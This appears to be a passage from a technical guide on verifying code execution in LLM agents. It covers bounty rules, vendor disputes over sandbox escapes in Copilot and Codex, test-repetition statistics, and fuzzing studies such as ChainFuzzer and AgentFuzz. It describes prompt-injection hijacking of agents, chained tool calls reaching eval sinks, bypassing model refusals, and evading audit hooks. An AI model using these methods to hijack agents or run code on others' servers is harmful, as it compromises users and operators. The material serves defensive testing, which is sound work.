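Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, for the consumer version of Copilot, also excludes cases in which the model only pretends to run code. In the program's terms, last revised in April 2026, Microsoft asks reporters for the conversation's ID, which should help it examine the original exchange instead of relying on a screenshot. The terms don't specifically exclude code that runs in a sandbox, but a report must show a security impact, and prompt injection that affects only the attacker typically earns nothing.

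Microsoft's maximum award depends on the type of flaw behind an apparent execution. It pays up to $30,000 for code injection, $20,000 for server-side request forgery and $8,000 for cross-site scripting. A tester who mistakes a script running in their own browser for code running on Microsoft's server would be reporting a flaw with a maximum award nearly four times that of the actual one.

Anthropic's May 2026 terms exclude hallucinations and require a working proof of concept. For Claude Code, the company accepts reports of commands that run without the required user approval, although it warns that many will duplicate problems it is already fixing. But if a user chooses a mode that lets the agent edit files without asking, and other software on the computer then executes an edited file, Anthropic holds the user responsible.

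In *Systems Sandboxing*, an older page about its bounty programme, Google says it accepts a report once the tester's code has triggered a sandbox violation, and asks testers to stop there even if the sandbox contained the attack. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's approach, but the page covers vulnerable software as well as services that let users run code. For example, a photo-conversion service might have a flaw that makes it execute part of an uploaded picture. Its users are supposed to be able to convert pictures, not run programs, so the flaw is real (explanation E) even if a sandbox limits the damage. Users of a code interpreter, however, have permission to run programs inside it.

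Google's 2025 rules make a similar distinction for code that runs in the browser. Google hosts untrusted content on separate web domains, and running JavaScript there doesn't count as a bug unless it affects sensitive user data. Google's newer programme for AI products also pays according to what an attacker can reach. SecurityWeek reports that its highest award is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product.

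In March 2026, OpenAI widened what it accepts by opening a second programme for safety problems, including cases in which an outsider uses text to take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful. To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time. Reports that a user gained access beyond their permissions still belong in the security programme. SecurityWeek reported that the new programme follows the security programme's rules, with several additions.

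These large companies have unusually detailed rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Nine policies accepted reports of unauthorised access to data and none excluded them, while one accepted reports of hallucinations and six excluded them. A report that proves access to someone else's data is therefore much more likely to qualify than one that shows only surprising output.

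A tester should recheck the terms shortly before a test. Microsoft revised its Copilot terms 15 times between their launch in October 2023 and April 2026, sometimes changing which products they covered.

### When a vendor calls execution a feature

Someone who helped build OpenAI's code interpreter explained the company's position in a comment on *Jailbreaking GPT-4's Code Interpreter*. The commenter called the product "A code execution service" and wrote that neither Python nor the model was meant to be a security boundary. The sandbox held nothing private, according to the commenter, so seeing its files was no more surprising than seeing those on a rented AWS machine. The commenter also warned that the model was unreliable about its own limits. A model's refusal to run a command therefore doesn't show that the command is forbidden, so a tester who persuades the model to run it hasn't necessarily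 broken through any protection.

This argument is convincing when the code can affect only the person who asks for it. In Copilot's sandbox, for example, Bernard found a way to become `root`, the user with full control, inside the container. Bernard described the gain as "Absolutely nothing!" The container had no interesting files and could not contact the internet, and Bernard saw no way out of it. Microsoft fixed the flaw, rated it moderate and paid no bounty.

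The argument is weaker if the isolation fails. In 2026, Rubrik Zero Labs described an attack in which a malicious document caused code to run in Microsoft 365 Copilot's sandbox, escape to the host and reach a victim's data. Copilot was meant to run Python when processing a document, but not to give the document's author access to the reader's data.

The vendor's argument also fails if an outsider can choose the code. Flowise's CSV Agent was meant to run Python too, which explains why there was a Python environment but not why a stranger without an account could use it to control the server.

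In one case, OpenAI confirmed the reported behavior of its coding agent, Codex, but rejected the report. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes how malicious JavaScript in a project folder could escape the agent's sandbox and run code as the current user, but only if the victim asked Codex to work on that folder. By Zero Day Initiative's account, OpenAI reproduced the behavior on 6 April and a week later declared it out of scope for the bounty. Zero Day Initiative replied that it wanted no payment and asked when a fix would come. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product, and Zero Day Initiative published its advisory on 28 April.

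OpenAI's answer gives good reason to expect fewer victims, because fewer people would have used the affected part of the product, but it doesn't show that the sandbox worked. In September, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) described another flaw that let an outsider run code as the current user, this time through a malicious page or file, and OpenAI fixed it. Both flaws gave the same access, so access alone doesn't explain why OpenAI treated them differently.

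Researchers sometimes claim too much as well. TecnetOne describes a dispute over reports by the researcher John Russell, one of which involved running commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Russell considers manipulating an AI system beyond its intended limits a security concern, while Microsoft requires a violation of a security boundary. Microsoft's standard is better for deciding whether a report shows RCE, because a model's instructions often set limits that nothing enforces. But the vendor shouldn't be the only one to decide where those boundaries are, as the Codex case shows.

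### Judging the boundary and the access gained

A tester can usually resolve such a dispute by asking which boundary, if any, the input crossed, and what its author could then read, change or run that they couldn't before. A boundary is a limit the system is supposed to enforce, such as the separation between two customers or between a sandbox and its host, or a requirement that the user approve a command. The execution is a feature if the input crossed no boundary; otherwise, its severity depends largely on the access gained.

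| Case | Boundary crossed | Access gained | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ChatGPT user runs Python in the code interpreter | None | None | Feature |
| Bernard becomes `root` in Copilot's container | Between two accounts in one container | Files of no value | Minor vulnerability |
| A document's code escapes Copilot's sandbox | Between the document's author and its reader, and between sandbox and host | The reader's data | Serious vulnerability |
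| A stranger's message runs code through Flowise | Between a chat message and the server | Everything the service account can reach | Critical RCE |
| A project folder gets past Codex's sandbox | Between the folder's author and the user's computer | Everything the user's account can reach | RCE, even if no bounty covers it |
| Other software runs a file that Claude Code edited without asking | None under Anthropic's rules | Depends on the software that runs the file | Disputed if an outsider chose the edit |

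The Claude Code case is difficult because the user did give permission. Anthropic can fairly argue that someone who switches off approval accepts the agent's mistakes. But a user who lets the agent edit files has not obviously agreed to let the author of a downloaded project choose the edits. Anthropic limits the risk by automatically approving only file edits and a fixed set of file commands within the working folder. The agent still asks before running other commands, so a command that skipped that approval would clearly exceed what the user allowed.

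The same questions help when code execution is only the first step in a finding. Lupin & Holmes' *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (2025) starts with Gemini writing a short Python program and offering a "Run in Sandbox" button. Pressing that button crossed no security boundary. The finding is the leak of some of Gemini's source code, which Google had not meant to give users.

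GitHub applies a similar rule to prompt injection in its Copilot coding assistant. A report that outside text influenced the assistant's output earns nothing, but it may qualify if the text caused an unauthorised action or exposed another customer's data.

A tester doesn't have to explore further to establish how severe a finding is, and Anthropic's terms forbid exploiting a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove it. If a tester's code reaches a sandbox that the tester had no permission to use, the tester already has enough to report. The owner can then use a planted token to check whether the same input reaches the host, without anyone opening a customer's file.

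## Repeating tests when the model's behaviour varies

A tester may get code to run on a company's server on Monday, then send exactly the same message on Tuesday and get a refusal. The flaw may still be there, because the model may not have written the tool call needed to reach it. The test succeeds only if the model writes the right call and the application runs the code in it. Whether the model writes that call often varies from run to run, but the application is ordinary software, which usually handles the same call the same way.

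The overall success rate is the rate for the first step multiplied by the rate for the second. Suppose a tester sends the same message ten times to an application like Microsoft's hotel agent. In six runs, the model changes the text in the city field so that it is no longer valid code. In the other four, it copies the text exactly and the code runs. The test succeeded in only 40% of runs, but the sink ran the code every time it received it intact. A developer who saw only the 40% might try to improve the model's instructions when the fault is in `eval()`.

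### Why identical requests produce different tool calls

A language model writes one word fragment at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a customer-support agent that has a 64% chance of looking up the order first. Otherwise it escalates the case, asks a question or denies the request. Halving the temperature raises the chance of a lookup to 87%.

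At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable next token, so identical requests should get identical replies. In practice they often don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a Qwen model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

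The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this tiny difference can change the model's choice when two fragments have nearly the same score. A tester's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

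Thinking Machines Lab changed the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies became identical. A company that runs its own open-weight model can do the same, but the model will run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

Customers of a hosted model have less control. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with thousands of requests using fixed random seeds, which should make the random choices repeatable, but the replies still differed at a few points. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

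A small difference in wording can change what an agent does next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 fragments, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and failed to fix the bug, while the second searched a whole folder and fixed it. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between runs but didn't make the agents' overall scores steadier.

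Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if each of *L* random decisions comes out the same way in two runs with probability at most *κ*, the runs agree on all of them with probability at most *κ*^*L*. With 20 decisions and a probability of 95% for each, that limit is about 36%. The paper was written partly because two customers of an AI security scanner scanned unchanged code twice and got different numbers of findings. A tester who uses such a scanner shouldn't assume that a finding missing from the second scan has been fixed.

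Some parts of a run vary more than others. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched exactly. A tester should therefore compare tool calls rather than the wording of replies.

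Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did little harm, since "Alice" and "alice" may find the same contact. Small differences matter more in code, where one missing bracket can stop it from running. In a test for RCE, the model may choose the right tool every time and still fail because it slightly altered the argument.

### Replaying a recorded tool call

The application's owner can take the model out of the test by replaying a tool call that it wrote earlier:

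1. The owner finds a run in which the tester's message produced the tool call, and saves the call exactly as the model wrote it.
2. The owner replaces the random string in the saved call with a new one, so that an old answer can't pass.
3. The owner resets a test copy of the application and gives it the saved call in place of the model's output.
4. The owner checks for the correct computed value, a callback or a planted token, as in the original test.

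If the code runs every time, the application is vulnerable to that call, however rarely the model writes it. The owner can also repeat the replay 30 times without paying for any model calls.

Many tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and software exists for calling these tools without a model. For example, FastMCP, a framework for building them, includes a command that calls a tool with test arguments. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes another program that accepts arguments in two ways. One converts values, so that the text "012" becomes the number 12, while the other passes all arguments unchanged. A replay needs the second, because conversion can change the arguments the model wrote.

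Calling a tool directly can give a false positive, because it skips any checks the application makes between the model and the tool. If a filter would normally block the call, the code might run in the replay but never in real use. The owner should therefore insert the saved call where the application normally receives the model's output.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that replays past failures in this way. It supplies the model's recorded tool call and runs the tool's current code. In one of the paper's six examples, a request was for about $1,000 of shares, but the tool treated the figure as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. In all six examples, the test failed with the faulty tool and passed with a version that included a safety check.

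For comparison, Chawla and Koul replayed the tool's recorded result. That test gave the same verdict on the faulty and repaired versions, because neither ran. An RCE replay that reused the tool's old output would go wrong in the same way, since it would return the old hash without running any code. The six examples used simulated models, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, fixes and tests together. Their results show that the method works, but not how many faults it would catch in a real company's software.

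A replay can't replace the original run, because an owner can run any code they like through a Python tool, and doing so doesn't show that an outsider could. The original record shows that the tester's message produced the call, and the replay shows what the application does with that call.

### ChainFuzzer's repeated runs

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested for flaws that can appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might search the web for a patch, download a script, save it and run it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they can run a stranger's code.

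The study covered 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. ChainFuzzer, the testing system, first searched the source code and found 199 tools whose input could reach a sink. It then worked backwards to find other tools that could supply that input, which gave 2,388 possible chains. For each chain, it wrote a prompt asking the agent to carry out the steps, and it accepted the prompt once the agent had completed the chain five times in a row. Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 reproducible vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed most of the vulnerabilities.

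The first version of a prompt often failed for mundane reasons. It might ask the agent to run a file that no earlier step had created, or give a later tool the wrong kind of input. ChainFuzzer compared the record of tool calls with the intended chain, found where they diverged, and edited that part of the prompt. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a sample of 200 chains, using ten runs for the first row of the table and five for the second:

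| Measure | Initial prompts | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed the intended chain | 27.05% | 95.45% |
| Prompts that succeeded five times in a row | 9.5% | 92.5% |

If every initial prompt had worked 27% of the time, only about 1 in 700 would have succeeded five times in a row. Almost 1 in 10 did, so the prompts must have differed widely, with some working nearly every time and many hardly ever. Repeating a prompt won't help if it asks for a missing file. After several failures, a tester with access to the tool calls should read them before trying again.

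These percentages measure only whether the agent made the intended calls. Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities when they included methods for getting past model refusals, and 132 in the same application code without those methods. A test that treated a refusal as evidence of safety would therefore have missed most of the flaws.

The rules for counting a vulnerability depended on its type. For code injection, the test input had to reach a function such as `eval()` and produce an observable effect. For command injection, the input only had to influence the arguments of a function that starts commands. Under the second rule, a case can count even if no command ran, perhaps because a sandbox blocked it, or if the tester controls only part of a fixed command, as in the mistaken report about the Vivotek device.

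Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 79 were code injection and 121 were command injection. The rest were server-side request forgery and injection into databases or page templates. The code injections are better evidence of execution than the command injections, each of which still needs a check that a command ran.

Even when a tester observes an effect, the execution may have been allowed. In 135 of these 200 cases, the input came from the user's message, and some agents are meant to run code for their users. The other 65 used outside material, such as a web page or a file, whose author would rarely have permission to run code.

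### What a small number of runs can show

One correct answer to a well-designed computed challenge is enough to show that code ran. Repeated runs measure how reliably the prompt works. Each run either succeeds or fails, so calculating reliability is simpler than analysing response times.

If a prompt succeeds in all five runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is only about 55%. A prompt that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05, and a prompt with a lower success rate would do so less often. The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the success rate when every run fails.

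| Successes | 95% bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | At least 34% |
| 5 of 5 | At least 55% |
| 8 of 10 | At least 49% |
| 10 of 10 | At least 74% |
| 0 of 10 | At most 26% |
| 0 of 30 | At most 10% |
| 0 of 300 | At most 1% |

OpenAI's safety programme requires an attack on a victim's agent to work at least half the time. By these bounds, five successes in five runs are just enough to support that claim with 95% confidence, while eight in ten fall slightly short.

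If a prompt never succeeds in *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate *p* is about 3/*n*. The exact bound is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The approximation is a little too high when *n* is small, giving 30% for ten runs instead of 26%. Ten failures are therefore consistent with a prompt that works a quarter of the time.

A tester can also calculate how many runs to plan. A prompt that works 27% of the time has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, because 1 − 0.73^10 is about 0.96. At a success rate of 10%, the tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance. These figures apply to a single prompt with a steady rate, and would be wrong for a prompt picked at random from ChainFuzzer's initial set, where 27% was the average of very different rates.

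The same caution applies to attacks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST describes how researchers used prompt injection to try to make an agent perform five kinds of harmful task. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when they tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, nearly all would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some must have had very little chance of working.

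An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Requiring five successes in a row is useful for choosing a prompt that other people can reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a prompt that works once in 20 attempts may still give an attacker control of the server.

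These calculations assume that the tester counts every run. A reporter whose prompt works 10% of the time could make 50 attempts, get about five successes and send the company only those five. The tester should decide on the number of runs in advance and report the failures too. "All the runs agreed" is also a weak summary unless the tester gives the number of runs. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, illustrates this with a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs all agree 73% of the time (0.9^3 + 0.1^3), but eight runs all agree only about 43% of the time.

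### What to hold fixed and record

A success rate describes one set of conditions. If those conditions change halfway through the test, the tester is averaging two different rates. The tester or the owner should keep the following the same in every run and write them down:

| Condition | What can go wrong if it changes |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | A new version may write different tool calls, and two providers may run the same open-weight model differently |
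| Settings and developer instructions | A different temperature or reasoning level may change the choice of tool or its arguments |
| Fresh session | The model may copy an answer from an earlier run |
| Memory | A saved note from one test may influence the next |
| Files and other stored data | A file left by the first run may let the second succeed when it should fail |
| Tool list | A new tool may give the model another way to produce the same effect |

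The tester should save the settings the application sent, because they may differ from the intended ones. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests didn't include a temperature, so the models used the provider's default.

Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the whole run, including the text the model received, its output, the tool call, the result and any retries. Each retry needs its own entry, because if an application retries after a failure and logs only the success, the measured success rate will be too high.

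An outside tester can't see or control most of this, but they can start a new conversation for each run and switch off memory. They can also record the date, time, account, displayed model name and conversation ID so that the owner can look up the rest.

### Retesting after the model changes

Suppose a prompt works in eight runs out of ten, then fails ten times after the provider updates the model. The update has probably made the model less likely to write the tool call. If the application's code hasn't changed, the sink will still run any code that reaches it. Another prompt or the next model may produce the call.

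NIST's researchers found a similar problem with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time. The researchers then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for the new version, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. A company that had repeated only the old attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk.

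The owner should therefore run the original prompt again and also replay the recorded tool call:

| Original prompt | Replayed tool call | What the owner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Still produces the call | Code runs | The flaw is still there and the old prompt still reaches it |
| No longer produces the call | Code runs | The model has changed, but the flaw is still there |
| Still produces the call | Code does not run | The application now stops this call |
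| No longer produces the call | Code does not run | Both may have changed |

When the code doesn't run, the owner should also replay a harmless call to the same tool. If that fails too, the update may have renamed the tool or changed the format of its arguments, and the owner will need a new recording.

A successful block shows only that the repair stops the recorded input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to their repaired tools, such as altering a comparison in a safety check, to see whether their tests would detect them. The tests missed 141 of the changes. None of these let the recorded unsafe action through, but 110 were undetectable by any test built from those recordings. A repair can also stop one tool call and leave a slightly different one working, as happened when NVIDIA got past PandasAI's mitigations.

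The owner should test other inputs that reach the same sink and preferably restrict what the sink accepts. Wu and colleagues recommend replacing a tool that runs any command text with one that runs a fixed command and checks each argument. This protection doesn't depend on how the model responds to a prompt, so it should still work after the next model update.

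## Confirming execution from source code, logs and runtime traces

An outside tester has to infer from a reply, a delay or a callback that code ran. The application's owner can use source code, logs and runtime traces to follow a request from component to component and find where the tester's text ran as code, or where it stopped before running.

### One marked request, from message to reply

In this invented example, a shop's AI assistant has a tool called `set_quantity`. The tool should receive a number such as 3, but the developer used `eval()` to convert the text to a number. The tester asks the assistant to set the quantity to a short Python expression that hashes a fresh random string and keeps the first 12 digits. The correct answer is `5be09a41d7c3`. The trace below shortens the random string to `m4x9`.

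| Time | Component | Record | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02.1 | Web server | Request `r-301` contains `m4x9` | The tester's message arrived |
| 10:15:04.6 | Model connection | The model's response contains call `c-17` to `set_quantity`, with the expression as its argument | The model wrote the call |
| 10:15:04.7 | Tool-call parser | Call `c-17`, with the same argument | The application accepted the text as a tool call |
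| 10:15:04.7 | Monitor in process 4127 | `compile` event, with source text that contains `m4x9` | Python received the argument as source code |
| 10:15:04.7 | Monitor in process 4127 | `exec` event | Python was about to run the compiled code |
| 10:15:04.7 | Operating system | Process 4127 is the shop application, on machine `app-2` | The code ran in the application itself |
| 10:15:04.8 | Tool runner | Result of `c-17` is `5be09a41d7c3` | The code finished and returned the right value |
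| 10:15:06.3 | Web server | The reply to `r-301` contains `5be09a41d7c3` | The result reached the tester |

The random string links the message to the tool call and the source code. The call number links the tool's result to the model's request, and the process number links the monitor's entries to a particular program and machine. Matching entries by time alone is unreliable on a busy service because it may handle several customers' requests in the same tenth of a second.

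A missing entry shows the owner where to look next. If the model wrote a call but the parser didn't log it, the application probably ignored the call. If there is a `compile` event but no `exec` event, a filter may have inspected the code and rejected it. If the tool runner returned the right digits but the monitor recorded nothing, either another program did the calculation or the monitor was tracing the wrong process.

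The operating system's log would not have been enough here, because code passed to `eval()` runs inside an existing process and the log would show no new program. A sink that starts a shell command does create a new process, and the log entry for that process should include the full command and the process that started it.

### Imitation tool results in the log

The entry for the model connection shows only what the model wrote. Gurram found that a model may write a tool call and, in the same output, an answer that assumes the call's result. If an application saves such output as one block of text, its log may contain a call and a line labelled "tool result", both of which the model wrote.

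The owner should take the result from the component that ran the tool. That component should save the result before the model receives it. If the model's provider runs the tool on its own servers, the owner has to rely on the provider's separate record of the result.

An outsider may also be able to plant false log entries. If the application copies messages into a plain text log, a message containing a line break followed by a well-formed entry can look like two entries. Storing each message as a single quoted field prevents this.

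### Why an evaluating function in the source code is only a lead

A reviewer with the source code might begin by searching for `eval(`. In a language-model application, many of the matches won't run text as code. In PyTorch, a library for neural networks, `model.eval()` switches a network from training to normal use. Python's `ast.literal_eval()` reads simple values such as numbers and lists without running code.

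A real sink may still be harmless if the developer passes it only fixed text or the application restricts the input first. The agent platform Bisheng, for example, calls `eval()` only on input that matches a pattern for certain numeric values. The reviewer has to trace the argument back to its origin and check every route to the sink, because another route may bypass the restriction.

Tracing is difficult in agents because the model often chooses the next function while the program runs. The call in the source code may be just `tool.run(...)`, where `tool` could be any item in a list. Static analysis may miss the connection between the user's message and the sink, or connect the message to the wrong function.

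### Watching the sink with Python audit hooks

The monitor in the shop example is an audit hook, a function that Python calls when a program performs certain sensitive operations, such as importing a module, opening a file or running text as code. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed audit hooks because monitoring from outside Python often lacks context. An operating-system monitor may record that something started listening on a network port without recording what led to it. It may also record every use of `curl` but miss a Python program that makes the same web request with a Python library.

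`sys.addaudithook(print)` prints every audit event, which is far too much output for a real application. Even importing a source file raises a `compile` event. A more useful hook saves only the `compile` events whose source text contains the tester's random string. It must also save the `exec` event that follows in the same thread, because that event contains the compiled code instead of the source text.

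A `compile` event alone doesn't prove execution, because Python also raises it when a program only parses code, as `ast.literal_eval()` does. Python raises the `exec` event just before the code runs, so the owner still needs the returned value or another effect to show that the code finished. Python's *Audit events table* lists the events and their arguments for CPython, the standard implementation of Python. Other implementations may raise different ones.

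Audit hooks can't contain hostile code. Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) warns that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks added from within Python. In a discussion of the documentation, vstinner (2021) called audit events "a whack a mole game" because hooks miss any operation that has no event, and Heimes (2021) added that hooks may not fire very late in Python's shutdown.

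These weaknesses matter less in an authorised test, where the tester's harmless code isn't written to avoid being recorded. A recorded event that contains the random string is still good evidence that the text reached Python as code, though the lack of one is weaker evidence that it didn't.

### AgentFuzz's search of 20 agents

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined source review with runtime monitoring in AgentFuzz, a system they presented at USENIX Security in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*. They tested it on 20 popular open-source agents that offer a web service. AgentFuzz found 828 places where the agents' code called sinks, which included functions that send web requests or query databases as well as functions that run code.

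For each location, AgentFuzz works as follows:

1. It finds the functions that lead to the sink by working backwards through the source code.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use them.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which functions run, and revises the request to get closer to the sink. It spends up to five minutes on each location.
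4. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz replaces part of it with a harmless test value, such as `print(1)`, and checks whether that value arrives as code.

One agent had a document-search tool that passed the text after a colon to `eval()`, but only if the text contained `source_doc`. A successful request had to make the agent choose this tool over a similar one and include the keyword. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues switched off request revision, AgentFuzz found 25 flaws instead of 34.

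The check in step 4 uses audit hooks and Python's tracing function, which follows a program as it runs. It examines the structure of the code as well as its text, because a test value can reach `eval()` without being executed. For example, `eval("len('print(1)')")` counts the characters in the string `print(1)` but doesn't run it as code.

AgentFuzz reported 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, and a manual review confirmed them all. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also showed on their own servers that all 34 were exploitable, in some cases by bypassing model refusals or code restrictions.

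Not all of the confirmed flaws are RCE:

| Type of flaw | Confirmed reports | Direct route to running code? |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 13 | Yes |
| Command injection | 5 | Yes |
| Template injection, in which input becomes part of a page template that can run code | 2 | Yes |
| Server-side request forgery | 10 | No |
| Database injection | 4 | No |

Even for the 20 flaws that can run code, the owner still has to check whether the user had permission to run it there.

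### What the 83 unflagged sinks contained

AgentFuzz's perfect record on its 34 reports doesn't show how many flaws it missed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 83 of the unflagged locations at random and read the code around each one:

| What the reviewers found | Locations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A user could not control the input to the sink | 78 | 93.98% |
| The application restricted the input first | 4 | 4.82% |
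| The location was vulnerable and AgentFuzz had missed it | 1 | 1.20% |

This is the best evidence that a sink in source code is only a lead, since 82 of the 83 sampled locations were safe. The one vulnerable location still matters because the sample covers only about a tenth of the roughly 794 unflagged locations. If the sample is representative, about 10 of them are vulnerable, with a 95% upper bound of about 44.

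Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 34 of 35 vulnerabilities (97%). The true share is probably lower, because the calculation includes only flaws that somebody had already found. AgentFuzz reported nothing in PandasAI, although CERT/CC described a flaw in older versions. Unless the researchers tested a later version or left out known flaws, AgentFuzz missed a serious one.

### Why LLMSmith's error rate rose from 14% to 97%

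Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran LLMSmith's source-code analysis on the same 20 agents. It produced 10 true reports, all of which AgentFuzz had also found, and 332 false ones. Liu, Deng and colleagues, who built LLMSmith, had reported a much lower error rate in their own evaluation:

| | LLMSmith's own evaluation | Comparison with AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 11 frameworks | 20 complete agents |
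| True reports | 44 | 10 |
| False reports | 7 | 332 |
| Share of reports that were false | 13.7% | 97.1% |

Much of the difference comes from the software. A framework offers functions that developers build into their applications. Liu, Deng and colleagues looked for chains of calls from those functions to a sink, and counted a chain as correct if it could run arbitrary code. In a complete agent, the user's message also has to pass through the application's code and reach the sink in a usable form. A chain of calls may exist even if the input always comes from the developer rather than the user.

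LLMSmith's source analysis follows calls between functions but not the data that passes through them, so it doesn't check where the input comes from. Liu, Deng and colleagues chose this method for speed and expected a person to review the results. The comparison counts the reports before such a review, so it measures how much work LLMSmith would leave for the reviewer. The reviewer would have a lot to do, with 332 false reports for every 10 true ones.

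The false reports had three main causes: input that users couldn't control, restrictions that LLMSmith didn't detect, and functions that it connected only because their names matched. Matching functions by name had caused little trouble in the frameworks, where Liu, Deng and colleagues found errors in only 2% of the extracted chains.

LLMSmith also missed 25 of the 35 known flaws. In nine cases it couldn't follow a call whose target was set at runtime. In the other 16, the sink wasn't `eval()`, `exec()` or `subprocess.run()`, the only three functions it searched for. The 14 web-request and database flaws involve none of those functions, so the comparison is a little unfair to a system built to find RCE. The nine calls it couldn't follow are a more serious weakness in a system with that purpose.

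### Stored input that runs in a later interaction

The flaw AgentFuzz missed was in Devika, an open-source coding agent. Devika stored text from the user's first message and passed it to a sink only during a second interaction in the same chat session. AgentFuzz tests one message at a time, so it never reached the second interaction.

A tester who starts a new conversation for every run, which is good practice when measuring a success rate, would also miss this flaw. To look for stored input, the tester should send the marked message and then a few ordinary messages in the same conversation while the monitor keeps running. If the application also runs scheduled jobs, the owner should leave the monitor on until those jobs finish.

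The owner also needs to search by random string instead of request number. In Devika's case, a trace of the first request would have shown no execution, and a trace of the second would have shown code that wasn't in the second message. If each message contains a different random string, the owner can tell which message supplied the code.

### Monitors in the wrong process

According to Dower, a hook added from Python covers only the interpreter that added it. A web application may have several worker processes, and each needs its own hook. If a worker passes a job to another program, the worker's hook will record at most the handover.

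When an application sends code to a container, the owner needs a monitor inside the container. The monitor's records should be sent outside the container, because the application may delete it as soon as the job ends. They should also include the container's name, since a process can have a different ID inside the container than on the host.

Before relying on an empty log, the owner should run a harmless expression containing a new random string at the suspected sink. If the monitor doesn't record it, the monitor is in the wrong place or isn't working. The owner can then fix the monitor and repeat the tester's request.

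### When the tool-call parser is the sink

Code can also run before any tool starts, because an unsafe parser may execute an argument while converting it. Ma and colleagues attributed three of their 41 vulnerabilities to applications mishandling the model's output while parsing it or passing it on. Their example is a flaw in vLLM, open-source software that companies use to run language models on their own servers.

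OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) confirms that vLLM's parser for the Qwen3-Coder model used `eval()` to convert some tool-call arguments. An attacker could reach it only if all of these were true:

- The server's operator had enabled tool calling.
- The operator had selected the Qwen3-Coder parser.
- The argument's type was missing from the tool's description, or the parser didn't recognise it.

Any logged-in user who could get the model to put code in such an argument could run that code on the server. The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and the developers fixed it in 0.10.1.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and says the login requirement keeps it from being critical.

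Attackers could exploit a similar flaw in Xinference, another program for running models, without logging in. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-61539* describes how the software passed tool calls from Llama 3 models to `eval()` in its own server process. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) lists a severity score of 10, the maximum, and a fix in version 2.7.0.

A trace of either flaw would show the `exec` event in the process of the software that runs the model, before the parser had finished. The tool might never start, so an owner who checked only its log could find no call and wrongly conclude that nothing had run (explanation A). Sandboxing the tool wouldn't help, because the code runs outside the sandbox. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that some agent developers had isolated their code-execution tools but left vulnerable sinks in the parsers.

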